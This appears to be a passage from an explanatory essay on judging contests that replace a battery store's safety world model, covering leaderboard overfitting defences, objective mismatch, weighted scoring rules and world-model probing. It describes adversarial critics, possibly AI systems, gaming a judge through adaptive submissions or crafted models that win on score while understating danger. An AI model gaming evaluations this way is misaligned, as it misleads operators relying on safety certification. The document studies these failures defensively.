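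Blum and Hardt's method, the Ladder, is simpler. The judge posts a new score only if it beats the previous best by a set margin, and otherwise repeats the previous best. If losses lie between 0 and 1 and the margin is 0.1, the posted score can improve only about ten times. This limits the number of ways the critic can react to the posted scores, so an ordinary correction for multiple tests can cover every possible reaction.

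For k submissions and n independent test observations, the Ladder's error is provably at most a constant times the cube root of log(kn)/n, whatever the competitor does. Under the majority-vote attack, an ordinary leaderboard's error grows much faster with the number of submissions, as √(k/n). No method can reduce the worst-case error below roughly √(log(k)/n).

The Ladder also has a version that sets its own margin, at one standard error of the difference between the new entry and the previous best. This version hardly changed the rankings when it was run on 1,785 real submissions to a Kaggle contest on photo quality. Little overfitting had occurred in that contest, so the result mainly shows that the Ladder doesn't harm honest competitors.

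A critic with several accounts can weaken the protection if each account has its own Ladder. *Toward a Better Understanding of Leaderboard* (2015) finds that the data needed then grows in proportion to the number of accounts. At the battery store, all critics should share one record of the best score so far.

Neither guarantee would be strong enough for the battery store, even if its hours were independent. With 100 submissions and 1,000 hours, the Ladder's theorem guarantees with 95% confidence only that the posted loss is within about 0.33 of the best rival's true loss, while A and B differ by just 0.0004 if the loss is squared error. Thresholdout's proof requires about 1.4 million hours to keep 100 answers within 0.1 of the truth, even with the smallest budget. Dwork and colleagues say the settings in their proof aren't meant for direct use.

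Another of their methods, SparseValidate, suits the contest better. The judge answers only yes or no and stops after a set number of yeses. If the judge is asked whether each rival passes the bar and stops at the first yes, every answer before that is no, so the critic could have planned its reactions in advance. The judge therefore needs to allow for only 100 rivals, and the bar of 3.3 standard errors is enough even against a critic who adapts.

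If the judge keeps testing on the same data until a second yes, the critic can choose later entries based on which rival passed first. The critic might then submit any of 5,050 rivals instead of 100, so the bar rises to about 4.3 standard errors and B needs about 5,500 hours. The judge must also delay the payments until the test data are retired, because a payment of $784 reveals a lead of 7.84 nats.

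Replacing the incumbent also reveals information about the test, because the next critic learns that the adopted rival did well on it. The next contest should therefore use new data. *Which Self-Improvements Should We Trust?* (2026) criticises AI systems that repeatedly improve themselves for ignoring the information that each decision to promote a new version reveals.

### How much overfitting happens in practice

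Overfitting has usually done little damage in human contests. *A Meta-Analysis of Overfitting in Machine Learning* (Roelofs et al., 2019) compared public and final rankings in over a hundred Kaggle contests and found little evidence of substantial overfitting. Blum and Hardt suggest that competitors may avoid it by unknowingly following the Ladder's rule, using the public score only to check whether a new entry clearly beats their last one.

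This is reassuring about ordinary competitors but less so about the battery contest. Kaggle decided the final ranking on separate data, so competitors had little to gain from overfitting the public scores. The photo contest also had 12,000 test examples, while the battery store may have only 20 accidents.

AI agents have shown a larger gap between the validation scores that guide their search and their performance on separate test data. *AIRA2* (Hambardzumyan, Baldwin and colleagues, 2026) recounts earlier experiments on MLE-bench, a benchmark in which agents enter past Kaggle contests. Choosing each agent's final entry by its test score instead of its validation score raised the share of attempts that won a medal by 9 to 13 percentage points.

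Hambardzumyan and colleagues then tested a stronger agent, based on Google's Gemini 3.0 Pro, on 30 of the contests. In one version, the agent made its own validation splits and reported its own scores. In the other, a separate program scored every entry on the same hidden data and used a second hidden set to choose the final entry. The results are average positions on the human leaderboards, where 100 is the best:

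| Evaluation | After 24 hours | After 72 hours |
|---|---|---|
| Agent reports its own scores | 56.8 | 56.3 |
| Separate program scores hidden data | 71.8 | 76.0 |

With hidden scoring, the agent kept improving on the test data. Choosing the final entry with the reused set worked almost as well as with the untouched one. Hambardzumyan and colleagues conclude that the earlier decline came from noisy evaluation, such as lucky splits and programming errors that inflated scores, and not from memorising data. They warn that memorisation could still become a problem as agents get more computing power. But a rival that wins on a lucky split is no more useful to a contest's judge than one that memorised the answers.

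Bespoke Labs' *AutoResearchExam*, published in September 2026, tests newer models, including OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1. The agents spend 24 hours on each of 29 research tasks and can submit as often as they like. They see a validation score after every submission but never the hidden test score. On average, their hidden scores kept rising throughout. In one run, however, Fable 5.1's hidden score fell when its validation score improved. Models that submitted more often did not do better on the hidden tests (correlation −0.26).

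Agents can search against the same validation data for a day and still make real progress. *What Fits (Into Few Tokens) Doesn't Overfit* (2026) investigates which property of ordinary machine learning research limits overfitting, and its title suggests short descriptions. Relatedly, Dwork and colleagues prove that if k bits can record everything the critic has learned from the held-out data, the chance of a false result grows by a factor of at most 2ᵏ. This bound depends on how much the critic learned from the test, whereas an MDL penalty depends on the length of the rival model.

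We can learn little from these averages about a critic who is rewarded for finding weaknesses in the test. An attack like the hour-by-hour one works every time if the judge allows it, even if ordinary competitors rarely try it.

### What the defences cost

The strongest defence is to freeze the rival program when the critic submits it, test it only on new data, and hide all scores until the test ends. This prevents leakage of past events and stops critics from tuning their entries to the scores. But the old log no longer counts towards the result, so even a single rival needs about 1,200 hours of new data, or seven weeks, for an even chance of reaching two standard errors. A critic who finds a programming mistake in the second week has to wait for the next contest. The judge can catch some of these mistakes by running each program on old data before the test begins.

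Many sealed rivals can be tested on the same new hours, as long as the bar is raised to account for how many there are. Giving each of 100 rivals its own 1,200 hours in turn would take about 14 years, and with a two-standard-error bar there would still be a 90% chance that at least one worthless rival passed.

The judge can also use the old data to shorten the list. If the judge ranks B and 100 worthless rivals on 1,000 old hours, B has about an 83% chance of finishing in the top 20. Only those 20 go on to the new test, so the bar falls to 2.8 standard errors. Hambardzumyan and colleagues similarly separated search from final selection. Leakage could still help a worthless rival reach the shortlist, but it would not help in the new test.

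The judge can also set a total error budget, for example a 5% chance that any worthless rival passes, and divide it unequally among the rivals. Suppose independent engineers think temperature is the most plausible of 100 claims. Before the test, the judge gives half of the budget to B and divides the rest among the other 99. B then needs about 1,200 hours for an even chance of passing. If the engineers had favoured the wrong claim, B would need 3,700 hours.

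| Arrangement for 100 rivals | New hours for B to have an even chance |
|---|---|
| Equal shares of the error budget | 3,300 |
| Shortlist of 20 from the old log | 2,400, if B makes the shortlist |
| Half of the budget for the most plausible rival | 1,200 if that is B, 3,700 if it is not |

Running the test for 3,300 hours instead of 1,200 also costs the operator about $1,260, because B would have saved 60 cents an hour over the extra 2,100 hours.

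Charging for each entry doesn't itself add waiting time. With a fixed prize of $1,840 and a bar of two standard errors, a worthless entry earns about $42 on average, so a $50 charge would make it unprofitable. Raising the bar to 3.3 standard errors reduces this to 94 cents, but an AI system may be able to write an entry for less than that. The charge doesn't limit the chance of a false win, because an overconfident critic may pay it many times. It can still shorten the wait for everyone else. If it reduced the number of entries from 100 to 10 before the judge set the bar, B would need 2,000 hours instead of 3,300.

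## Winning on cases that do not matter for safety

Testing sealed programs on new data makes it likely that a winning rival really predicts better. Adopting it can still make the store less safe, because the score adds up performance across all predictions, and safety may depend on only a small share of them.

Suppose the operator has adopted B as the incumbent, and the contest asks for hourly forecasts of whether a battery will overheat and whether the cooling fans will start. Most fan starts are routine. The true chance of a fan start is 0.6 by day and 0.4 by night, but B puts it at 0.5 in every hour. A critic submits a rival, C, which gives the correct chances for the fans but puts the chance of overheating at 0.01 in every hour that the store runs, whether the weather is hot or cool. The judge scores both models on a log from a period when the controller ran the store in all kinds of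 weather.

C gains an average of 0.020 nats an hour on fan starts. On overheating it loses 0.059 nats in each hot hour and nothing in cool ones, an average loss of 0.012 nats an hour overall. C therefore wins by 0.008 nats an hour. Over 1,000 hours its author can expect $838, slightly more than the $784 that B's author could expect for finding the effect of heat.

Under B, the verifier did not certify the controller in hot hours, because 0.06 is above the limit of 0.03. Under C, it certifies the controller in every hour, although the true chance in hot hours is still 0.06. Running the store through those hours costs the operator an extra 60 cents an hour on average.

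The defences against overfitting don't help, because C's lead is real. Its expected lead grows from just under one standard error after 1,000 hours to three after 10,000, so more data makes the judge more confident in C.

### Better forecasts, worse decisions

AI researchers call this problem objective mismatch. In model-based reinforcement learning, an agent learns a world model from experience and uses it to choose actions. Designers usually train the model to get a high log score on recorded data, but they judge the agent by the reward it earns. Lambert, Amos and colleagues (2020) named the problem in *Objective Mismatch in Model-based Reinforcement Learning* and measured it on two simulated tasks, balancing a pole on a moving cart and making a two-legged robot run.

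They trained 1,000 models for the first task and 2,400 for the second. Models with higher log scores on data from expert runs tended to earn more reward, but log scores on data that covered the full range of situations had no clear relationship to reward.

They then searched for a harmful model. Starting from a pole-balancing model with a reward of 176, they adjusted only its last layer, about 1% of its parameters, to lower the reward without lowering the log score. The reward fell to 98, and the log score rose slightly. The altered model led to nearly the same plans, except at one moment when a small change in its predictions had a large effect.

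These were small networks on simple tasks, but a critic who wanted the battery controller certified could run the same kind of search. Difference payments would at least make this expensive. A critic who improved the fan forecasts and left B's overheating forecasts alone could expect $2,014 over 1,000 hours, so the error in C costs its author $1,176. But a critic might still make the error by mistake, or might gain more than $1,176 from getting the controller certified.

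In *A Unified View on Solving Objective Mismatch in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Wei, Lambert and colleagues (2023) surveyed 46 papers that proposed remedies and still called objective mismatch a substantial research gap. They compare it to a familiar difficulty with automated vehicles, where engineers often develop the program that forecasts other cars' movements separately from the one that steers. Programs that pass their own tests may then fail when combined.

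The survey *Towards Safe World Models* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) likewise concludes that predictive accuracy alone does not establish safety. One reason is that a planner tends to favour actions whose results the model predicts too optimistically. If electricity prices peak on hot afternoons, a controller that plans with C will choose to run in exactly the hours when C is wrong.

Zou (2026), in *What Today's "World Models" Can and Cannot Tell Us About Safety*, adds that people use forecasts and safety arguments to answer different questions. A model may learn that collisions are more common in poor visibility, but a safety engineer needs to know how the risk changes if visibility gets worse or a sensor degrades. This is an argument, not an experimental result, but it applies to the battery store, where the verifier has to judge what would happen if the controller ran.

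### Models that differ only under feedback

Control engineers have a neat example of two models that look alike until somebody uses them. *Robust Performance*, a chapter of Åström and Murray's textbook *Feedback Systems*, compares these two descriptions of a machine:

P₁(s) = 100/(s + 1)

P₂(s) = 100/((s + 1)(0.025s + 1)²)

In this notation, each factor in the denominator represents a lag in the machine's response. P₂ has the same main lag as P₁ and two much shorter ones. If someone changes the machine's input once and then holds it constant, the two models predict almost the same output. JuliaControl's *When are two systems similar?*, a tutorial that works through the example in code, points out that noisy measurements would make it very difficult to tell which model fits better.

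Suppose a controller keeps adjusting the input by the gap between the output and its target. The output settles under P₁, but under P₂ the corrections arrive slightly too late and the output swings more and more widely.

A rival that left out the two short lags would be a shorter program than an incumbent that included them. It would score about the same on a log of uncontrolled runs, so it would win on description length. The verifier would then prove that the feedback loop is stable when it isn't.

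Engineers can measure this kind of difference with the ν-gap, a number from 0 to 1 that is small if two models behave alike under feedback. JuliaControl calculates 0.89 for P₁ and P₂, while the textbook gives 0.98. Glenn Vinnicombe, who developed the measure, recommended values below 1/3. A third model, 100/(s − 1), predicts an output that grows without limit when there is no feedback, but its gap from P₁ is only 0.02 because feedback makes the two behave almost identically. Comparing runs without feedback would therefore mislead the judge about both pairs.

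The danger also depends on the controller. With feedback one-fifth as strong, the machine described by P₂ is stable too. The judge can't tell which errors in a model are harmless without knowing which controllers the verifier must check.

### Which errors a model may make

Grimm, Barreto and colleagues (2020), in *The Value Equivalence Principle for Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, give a precise definition of a harmless error. It uses the Bellman operator, a standard calculation in reinforcement learning:

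T_π[v](s) = E[r(s, A) + γ v(S′)]

Here s is the current state, A is the action that policy π chooses, r is the immediate reward, and S′ is the next state. The function v assigns a number to each state, and γ sets how much the future counts. Two models are value equivalent for a set of policies and a set of functions if this calculation gives the same result under both for every policy and function in those sets.

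For the battery store, let v be 1 if a battery has overheated and 0 otherwise, and ignore the reward and γ. The calculation then gives the chance of overheating in the next hour. In a hot hour with the store running, that chance is 0.06 in reality and under B, but 0.01 under C. B is equivalent to the real store for this purpose because the calculation doesn't use its incorrect fan forecasts.

Grimm and colleagues prove that the model with the highest log score may not be value equivalent, even when another available model is. For example, C has a higher log score than B, but only B gives the right risk.

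They also prove that adding policies or functions shrinks the set of equivalent models until only a perfect model is left. If there are finitely many actions, one policy per action is enough to cover all policies. For a store that can only charge or stand idle, the judge would need to check two policies, "always charge" and "never charge". But checking them against reality takes data on both actions in every kind of state, which an ordinary log may not have.

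The choice of functions is just as important. A model judged only on trading income could ignore heat, as with Hutter's code lengths. Wang and colleagues warn that models built for one task may leave out facts that safety depends on. The functions therefore have to come from the safety specification, and the judge has to revisit them whenever the specification changes. For example, if the operator added a limit on fan noise at night, B's error about fans would start to matter.

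### Scoring what the specification uses

The simplest repair is to leave the fans out of the score. The log score for a pair of outcomes splits into a sum, as it does for successive hours:

ln p(overheating, fan) = ln p(overheating) + ln p(fan | overheating)

If the judge keeps only the first term, B can expect to lead C by 11.8 nats over 1,000 hours.

This could go too far if fan starts affect later temperatures. Suppose the specification limits the chance of any overheating in the next 24 hours, and a fan that fails to start lets heat build up over several hours. The judge can then score the 24-hour forecast of overheating directly, and a better model of the fans will count only as far as it improves that forecast.

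Scoring at the specification's horizon also exposes errors that build up. Wei and colleagues note that a model trained to predict one step ahead can become inaccurate over many steps. If 10 of the next 24 hours are hot and the store runs throughout, the true chance of at least one overheating event is 53%, but C predicts 21%. However, 1,000 hours contain only 41 complete days, so the judge has far fewer separate forecasts to score.

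The judge could instead keep scoring the fans and give overheating more weight. A weight of 1.7 is just enough to tie B with C. But if the models had to predict ten routine variables and C gained as much on each as it does on the fans, the weight would have to be 17. Separate totals for each variable are safer, because a large gain on one can't offset a loss on another.

### Judging only the disasters

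Even if overheating is what matters, scoring only the hours in which it happened would reward anyone who always predicts it. The table shows total log scores for only the overheating forecasts, on the record with 12 events in hot hours and 8 in cool ones.

| Forecast of overheating | The 20 hours with overheating | The 200 hot hours | All 1,000 hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| B (0.06 if hot, 0.01 if cool) | −70.6 | −45.4 | −90.2 |
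| C (always 0.01) | −92.1 | −57.2 | −102.0 |
| Alarmist (always 0.99) | −0.2 | −865.9 | −4,513 |

The alarmist wins easily on the hours with overheating and comes last on everything else. Scoring the hot hours avoids this problem because the judge can identify them before knowing what happened, and they include hours when nothing overheated.

*Forecaster's Dilemma* (Lerch, Thorarinsdottir and colleagues, 2015) shows the same reversal in a simulation. One forecaster makes the best possible forecast, and an "extremist" adds a large constant to it. Over all cases, the best forecast had an average log loss of 1.22 and the extremist's had 5.90 (lower is better). On the highest 5% of outcomes, the extremist scored better, with 1.88 against 2.30.

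The same effect appears in real data. One of four models of US economic growth and inflation had the best scores over the whole period from 1985 to 2011. It did poorly when only the most extreme tenth or so of quarters were scored, and a simpler model scored better for growth. On those quarters, all four models even appeared to predict inflation better a year ahead than for the current quarter, which makes little sense.

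Giving extra weight to disasters has the same fault in a milder form. Lerch and colleagues recount a result by Gneiting and Ranjan from 2011. If the judge multiplies a proper score by a weight w(y) that depends on the outcome y, and the true distribution is g, forecasters do best to report

f(y) = w(y)g(y) / ∫ w(z)g(z) dz

If hours with overheating count ten times as much as others, the most profitable forecast for a hot hour is 0.6/(0.6 + 0.94), or 0.39, instead of 0.06. For a cool hour it is 0.092 instead of 0.01. The verifier would then refuse the controller in both hot and cool weather.

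An operator can adopt this kind of scoring unintentionally. *Preventing the Forecaster's Evaluation Dilemma* (2023) describes how, soon after an extreme event, people ask whether anyone predicted it. A forecaster who expects to be questioned only after disasters has a reason to exaggerate the risk, since nobody checks the false alarms. Investigators of a battery accident should therefore look at each model's forecasts for all similar hours, including the uneventful ones.

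### Weighting part of a range

Some specifications concern a range of values, such as rack temperatures above 60 °C. Forecasters have scores that concentrate on such a range and stay proper. Gneiting and Ranjan's version for a forecast F and an outcome y is

∫ w(z)(F(z) − 1{y ≤ z})² dz

For each temperature z, F(z) is the forecast probability that the reading y will be no higher than z, and 1{y ≤ z} is 1 if y is no higher than z and 0 otherwise. The weight w(z) could be 1 above 60 °C and 0 below. The weight applies to temperatures, not hours, so a forecast that exaggerates the danger still loses points in quiet hours. With this kind of score, Lerch and colleagues' extremist dropped back to last place. *Towards Fair Comparisons of AI- and Physics-Based Weather Models for Extreme Events* (2026) uses a related score to compare weather models.

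Another option is the censored likelihood score, which Diks and colleagues proposed in 2011. If the reading is above 60 °C, the judge uses the log of the forecast density at that reading. If it is lower, the judge uses the log of the total probability the forecast gave to temperatures below 60 °C. The score therefore does not depend on how the model spreads its probability among safe temperatures.

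The same authors' conditional likelihood score is less suitable. It evaluates only the shape of the forecast within the dangerous range, and Holzmann and Klar (2016), in *Weighted scoring rules and hypothesis testing*, point out that it does not account for the total probability the forecast gives that range. If B and C agree about how hot an overheating rack gets and disagree only about how often racks overheat, they would receive the same conditional score.

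Statisticians disagree about how useful weighted scores are. Lerch and colleagues argue that if one of the two forecasts is exactly right, a test based on the ordinary log score is close to the most powerful possible. In their simulations, weighted scores had no consistent advantage even when both forecasts were wrong. Holzmann and Klar reply that a weighted score is meant to ignore what happens outside the chosen range, so someone who cares only about that range should prefer a forecast that does well inside it, however badly it does elsewhere.

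Holzmann and Klar's argument applies to the contest between B and C, where each model is wrong about something and only one of the errors is dangerous. But Lerch and colleagues are right that weighting can't make up for having too few accidents in the data.

### No losses where the certificate changes

The judge can also divide the record into regions before the contest and check the rival in each one. *SAFE* (2025) takes a similar approach to AI weather models. It divides the world's land into regions and scores a model separately in each, because the usual practice of averaging errors over the whole globe hides the places where the model does badly.

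At the battery store, the obvious regions are hot and cool hours. The effect of a rule that the rival must not lose in either region depends on who bears the burden of proof. The table assumes 200 hot hours and a one-sided significance test at the 5% level.

| Rule for overheating forecasts in hot hours | Chance that C passes |
|---|---|
| C must not do significantly worse than B | 34% |
| C must not have a lower total than B | 2% |
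| C must do significantly better than B | 0.04% |

C passes the first rule a third of the time because accidents are rare. But stricter rules can block good rivals. When B challenged A, B had an 18% chance of a lower total in at least one of the two regions, even though it was the true model. If a good rival had a 90% chance of winning in each of ten regions, it would win in all ten only 35% of the time.

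A sensible compromise is to apply the strictest rule only where the rival would turn a refusal into a certificate. C would have to do significantly better than B in hot hours, when it would let the controller run. B would not have had to meet this rule when it replaced A, because it only made the verifier stricter.

Any list of regions may leave out the variable that matters. The judge can partly avoid this by using the forecasts to define a region, such as every hour in which B puts the chance of overheating above 0.03 and C puts it below. This rule picks out the 200 hot hours even if nobody thought to list them. Batteries overheated in 12 of those hours, but C's forecasts imply only two. Lerch and colleagues explain that sorting by forecast is sound, unlike sorting by outcome.

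### Hours when the controller never ran

All these checks need a log in which the store ran in hot weather. Suppose that after adopting B, the operator switched the store off in hot hours, as the verifier advised. The operator would then stop collecting the evidence for B's prediction about hot weather. An idle store hardly ever overheats, and if B and C agree about idle stores, C's error no longer lowers its score. C's expected lead over 1,000 hours rises from 8 nats to 20, or 3.2 standard errors, and the two models tie if only overheating is scored.

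The judge can test C on the older log, but critics may have studied it, so a good score there would prove little. A bad score would still count against C, since a critic who had seen the data could have fitted C to them.

Statisticians often deal with a change of controller by reweighting the record. If the old controller ran the store in a random 1 in 20 hot hours and the new one would run it in all of them, each hot hour in which the store ran counts 20 times. But 200 hot hours would contain only about ten in which the store ran, and there is a 54% chance that no battery overheated in any of those ten. C would then look better than B. Wei and colleagues explain that the weights multiply in forecasts about a sequence of hours, which can make the estimate very noisy. If the old controller never ran the store in hot weather, the record contains no relevant hours to reweight.

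They also report a theorem that shows why a good score on old data may not carry over. Let J be the total reward that a policy π earns, with future rewards discounted by γ, either according to the model (M̂) or in reality (M). If no single reward is larger than R, then

|J_M̂(π) − J_M(π)| ≤ √2 γR/(1 − γ)² × (√ε_m + 2√ε_π)

The model error ε_m is the model's average shortfall in nats on data from the old controller, which is roughly what the contest measures. The policy gap ε_π measures how far the new controller's behavior differs from the old one's in the state where they differ most. If the old controller ran in 1 in 20 hot hours and the new one always runs, ε_π is ln 20, or 3.0. The term for the change of controller is then about 140 times the term for C's error. If the old controller never ran in hot hours, ε_π is infinite and the theorem guarantees nothing.

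*Efficient Adaptation of Reinforcement Learning Agents to Sudden Environmental Change* (2025) observes that a model that fits only the data from the agent's current behaviour is often tolerable for a single task, but that fixing this becomes critical when the environment changes. Replacing a controller, or certifying it for new conditions, is the same kind of change.

The operator can collect the missing evidence by deliberately running the store during some hot hours, with a technician ready to shut it down. Under the earlier assumptions, each such hour costs an extra $3 on average, so 200 of them cost $600. That is reasonable for studying overheating, but the operator should not use this method to measure how often batteries explode.

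### When caution loses

A deliberately cautious incumbent can lose to a dangerous rival even if the judge scores only overheating. Suppose the incumbent's builders knew that the chance of overheating was sometimes as high as 0.06 but not when, so they had it predict 0.06 for every hour instead of giving a range. C predicts 0.01 for every hour. On average, C scores 0.059 nats worse than the incumbent in each hot hour and 0.033 nats better in each cool one. Cool hours are four times as common, so C wins by 0.015 nats an hour overall. Over 1,000 hours, C's author can expect to earn about $1,500 for a model that puts the risk in hot hours at one sixth of its true value.

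The rule about new certificates handles this case well. B and C would both let the controller run in cool hours, where the cautious model forbids it. Each has an expected lead over the cautious model of 27 nats over 800 cool hours, more than five standard errors, which easily meets the rule's requirement for that change. C would also let the controller run in hot hours, where it loses.

### Disasters with no record

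The rule works only if the test includes some accidents. Suppose the true chance of a battery fire is 1 in 100,000 per hour, or about one fire every 11 years. A cautious incumbent estimates it at 1 in 1,000, and a rival estimates it at 1 in a billion. A 1,000-hour test has a 99% chance of passing without a fire, in which case the rival wins by 1.0 nat.

The rival also wins on average, with an expected lead of 0.86 nats after allowing for the small chance of a fire. It leads even though it understates the danger by a factor of 10,000 and the incumbent overstates it by a factor of only 100. This is because the incumbent loses a little in every hour without a fire, while the rival's much larger loss comes too rarely to affect the average much. Setting a minimum forecast wouldn't change this unless the minimum was close to the true risk.

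Weighting the score towards fires does not help if no fires occur. Lerch and colleagues found that if no observations fall in the range of interest, a weighted score favours whichever forecast gives that range less probability. In one of their simulations, extreme outcomes were more common than under a normal distribution. As they moved the threshold further out, tests on 100 observations stopped detecting the better forecast, and with some scores the tests increasingly favoured the worse one. *Evaluating forecasts for high-impact events using transformed kernel scores* (2022) likewise found that tests with one type of weighted score lost almost all their power as the number of observations above the threshold approached zero.

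The judge can at least refuse to lower the estimated risk on the basis of a short record with no fires. If no fire happens in n independent hours, the record rules out only hourly chances above about 3/n, with 95% confidence. After 1,000 hours that limit is 0.003, which is higher than the incumbent's 0.001, so the test is no reason to lower the incumbent's figure. To support a figure of 1 in 100,000, one store would have to run for 300,000 hours (about 34 years) without a fire.

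A hundred similar stores would collect that many hours in about four months. Those hours count only if the stores run the same batteries in the same conditions, including hot weather. Otherwise engineers have to estimate the fire risk in other ways, such as destructive tests on single cells. The incumbent's figure should stay out of the contest until they do.

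## What a win proves, and what happens to the incumbent

Suppose B beats A on new data by a margin too large to be luck, and also wins in the hot hours, when safety is at stake. The contest directly tests only whether B predicts better than A. Readers might also conclude from the win that A can be improved, and that A goes wrong because it ignores temperature.

If a blend of the rival and the incumbent predicts better than the incumbent alone, the incumbent can be improved, even if the rival loses to it. For example, a rival that gives overheating a chance of 0.20 in hot hours and 0.01 in cool ones should lose to A by about 8 nats over 1,000 hours, but a blend that weights the rival's forecast 20% and A's 80% would beat A by 6.1 nats.

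### Testing the critic's explanation

A rival can also win even if the critic's explanation is wrong. Suppose the critic who blamed Tuesdays returns with a program that uses both the day and the temperature. It makes the same forecasts as B, except that it multiplies the chance of overheating by 1.5 on Tuesdays. If B is true, the program will beat A by 7.6 nats on average over 1,000 hours, and the critic may claim that the win proves the point about Tuesdays.

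The judge can check by asking for a minimal rival, which is the incumbent with the named variable added and nothing else changed.

| Change to A | Expected lead over A in 1,000 hours (nats) |
|---|---|
| Tuesday rule only | −0.3 |
| Temperature only | 7.8 |
| Both | 7.6 |

The temperature accounts for the whole win, and the Tuesday rule slightly reduces it.

The named variable's contribution is harder to isolate in some rivals. A neural network that reads the temperature and the previous day's log may win because it has found a pattern in the log. The judge then needs a comparison rival that is just as flexible but lacks the named variable, and can get one by training the same network again with another year's temperatures. If the network leads A by 12 nats with the real temperatures and by 9 with the other year's, the real temperatures account for only 3 nats of the lead. Another year's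 temperatures have much the same daily and seasonal pattern, so this comparison also removes most of the credit due to the time of day or the season.

### Proxies

A rival can still pass both checks using a variable that has no effect on the batteries. Suppose air conditioning makes electricity demand heavy in 90% of hot hours and 10% of cool ones, but demand does nothing to the batteries. A critic who blames demand can submit a minimal rival that gives overheating a chance of 0.045 under heavy demand and 0.011 otherwise. Because demand is a proxy for heat, this rival should beat A by 4.7 nats over 1,000 hours, and should also beat the same program with scrambled demand figures.

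To find this out, someone has to propose temperature as an alternative and compare the two models. B should lead the demand model by only 3.2 nats over 1,000 hours. It would take about 2,500 hours for B to have an even chance of a two-standard-error lead, twice as long as against A. Most of the evidence comes from the 10% of hours in which heat and demand differ.

An operator could still save money with the proxy. Switching the store off when demand is heavy costs an average of $1.62 an hour, compared with $2.00 under A and $1.40 under B. But the verifier would certify the controller in hot hours with light demand, when the true chance of overheating is 0.06. The model would also fail if a new tariff moved demand to the night.

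### Same data, different causes

Sometimes no amount of ordinary data can settle the question. Suppose the log records, for each hour, whether charging was fast, whether the battery cabinet was warm, and whether a battery overheated. The cabinet is warm in 20% of hours. The chance of overheating is 6% in warm hours and 1% in the others, whatever the charging speed. Charging is fast in 80% of warm hours and 20% of the others.

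Two causal models fit this log equally well:

- Fast charging warms the cabinet, and a warm cabinet makes batteries overheat.
- The weather warms the cabinet, which makes batteries overheat and also prompts the controller to charge fast.

Both give every combination of the three variables the same probability, so their log scores are identical on any record of this kind. They disagree about what happens if the operator changes the charging speed:

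| Charging | Average chance of overheating if charging warms the cabinet | Average chance if it does not |
|---|---|---|
| As in the log | 0.020 | 0.020 |
| Always fast | 0.035 | 0.020 |
| Always slow | 0.013 | 0.020 |

If the specification limited the average chance to 0.03, the verifier would reject an always-fast controller under the first model and certify it under the second. Finer time stamps might show whether the warmth or the fast charging came first, but the order wouldn't settle the question if hot weather independently caused both.

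An experiment in which the operator sets the charging speed by tossing a coin each hour should put the right model 3 nats ahead after about 20 hours, assuming the hours are independent. This is quick because the operator only has to measure how often the cabinet gets warm, which happens much more often than overheating.

### Good directions and a strange map

Vafa, Chen and colleagues looked for this gap between prediction and understanding in neural networks in *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model* (2024). They trained transformers, the type of network behind most language models, on turn-by-turn directions through Manhattan. The true map had 4,580 intersections and 9,846 streets. One network learned from 2.9 million shortest routes. Nearly 100% of its predicted next turns were legal, and it found the shortest route for 97% of new pairs of start and destination.

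They then tested whether the network treated the same place consistently. If two routes reach the same intersection on the way to the same destination, the same continuations are legal after both. The network scored 0.10 on this test, where 1 is perfect, and another network trained on 91 million random walks through the city scored 0.50.

They also drew the map implied by the random-walk network's routes. The map included streets pointing in impossible directions and flyovers that do not exist. As a control, they added random mistakes to correct routes at the network's error rate, and the map drawn from those routes was much closer to the real one. So the network's mistakes did not seem to be merely random.

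The problem mattered once the route changed. Replacing 1% of the shortest-route network's turns with the legal turn it ranked lowest cut the share of valid routes from 99% to 66%, and replacing 10% cut it to 6%. A judge who scored only the next turn on ordinary routes would have found almost nothing wrong.

Beckmann, Queloz and Freitas (2026), in *World Modeling in Transformers*, later found a different explanation for the random-walk network's errors. The network had an accurate internal map but made illegal turns mainly because it lost track of its position, especially late in a long route with the destination still far away. They could identify the current intersection from the network's internal activity with at least 90% accuracy for 99.6% of intersections. When they edited the network's internal record of its position, its next move usually changed to suit the new place. Strengthening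 the position signal raised the share of routes that stayed on real streets from 91.5% to 97.3%.

A critic who blamed the random-walk network's map would therefore have had striking evidence but named the wrong flaw. That defence fails for the shortest-route network, in which only 12.7% of intersections passed the 90% test. The training method also matters. *Toward Consistent World Models with Multi-Token Prediction and Latent Semantic Enhancement* (2026) reports that networks trained on shortest routes treated the same place more consistently if they learned to predict several turns at once.

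### Kepler and Newton

Planetary motion is a similar test case. Kepler described orbits as ellipses, and Newton later explained them with a law of gravity that also applies to many other problems. In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) trained a transformer on 10 million simulated sequences of planetary positions. It predicted new positions with an R² above 0.9999, where 1 means no error.

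They then trained it further to predict the gravitational force on each planet and searched for a formula that fitted its predictions. Under Newton's law, the force is proportional to the product of the two masses divided by the square of the distance between them. The search found a different, nonsensical formula for each of five samples of solar systems, including one that depended only on the cosine of a cosine of a mass. For a comparison model that received the true masses, positions and velocities, it found Newton's law every time.

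Two replies disagree about what went wrong. Internò, Yamaguchi and colleagues (2026), in *The Observer Effect in World Models*, argue that the extra training damaged physical knowledge the network already had. They left the original network unchanged, applied a simple linear formula to its internal activity, and recovered the inverse-square pattern with correlations above 0.90 on unfamiliar cases. Retraining could reduce the correlation to about 0.05.

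In *From Kepler to Newton*, Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026) instead blame the network's design. Vafa and colleagues had divided each coordinate into 7,000 bins, and the network never fully learned which bins were close together. Liu and colleagues used continuous coordinates and varied how many past positions the network could see. Its internal activity closely tracked the gravitational force when it could see two positions, but tracked the shape of the ellipse when it could see 100.

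The network given 100 positions also predicted better, because fitting a whole ellipse is less sensitive to noise. A contest scored on ordinary orbits would therefore reward Kepler's model over Newton's force-based one. Liu and colleagues speculate that the force-based model would predict better in situations unlike the training data. If so, the winning model would be the wrong one for certifying a controller that does something new.

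### Rivals that nobody can read

If the winner is a neural network, the operator may not be able to audit it or prove anything useful about it. Dalrymple and colleagues rank ways of building a world model by how much safety each would provide if it worked. A black-box simulator is at level 1, just above having no world model, while causal models that human experts have fully audited are at level 3. Replacing A with the network could therefore improve the forecasts but weaken the safety guarantee.

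The network can still help people find what A lacks. *Scaling up Psychology via Scientific Regret Minimization* (Agrawal, Peterson and Griffiths, 2019) proposes comparing a readable model with a network's predictions instead of with the raw data, because the largest gaps between a model and the data often reflect chance. On average, the squared gap between data and model is the squared gap between truth and model plus the variance of the noise. For A, noise contributes 0.0192 of the 0.0196 total, or 98%, and the gap between truth and model contributes the other 0.0004.

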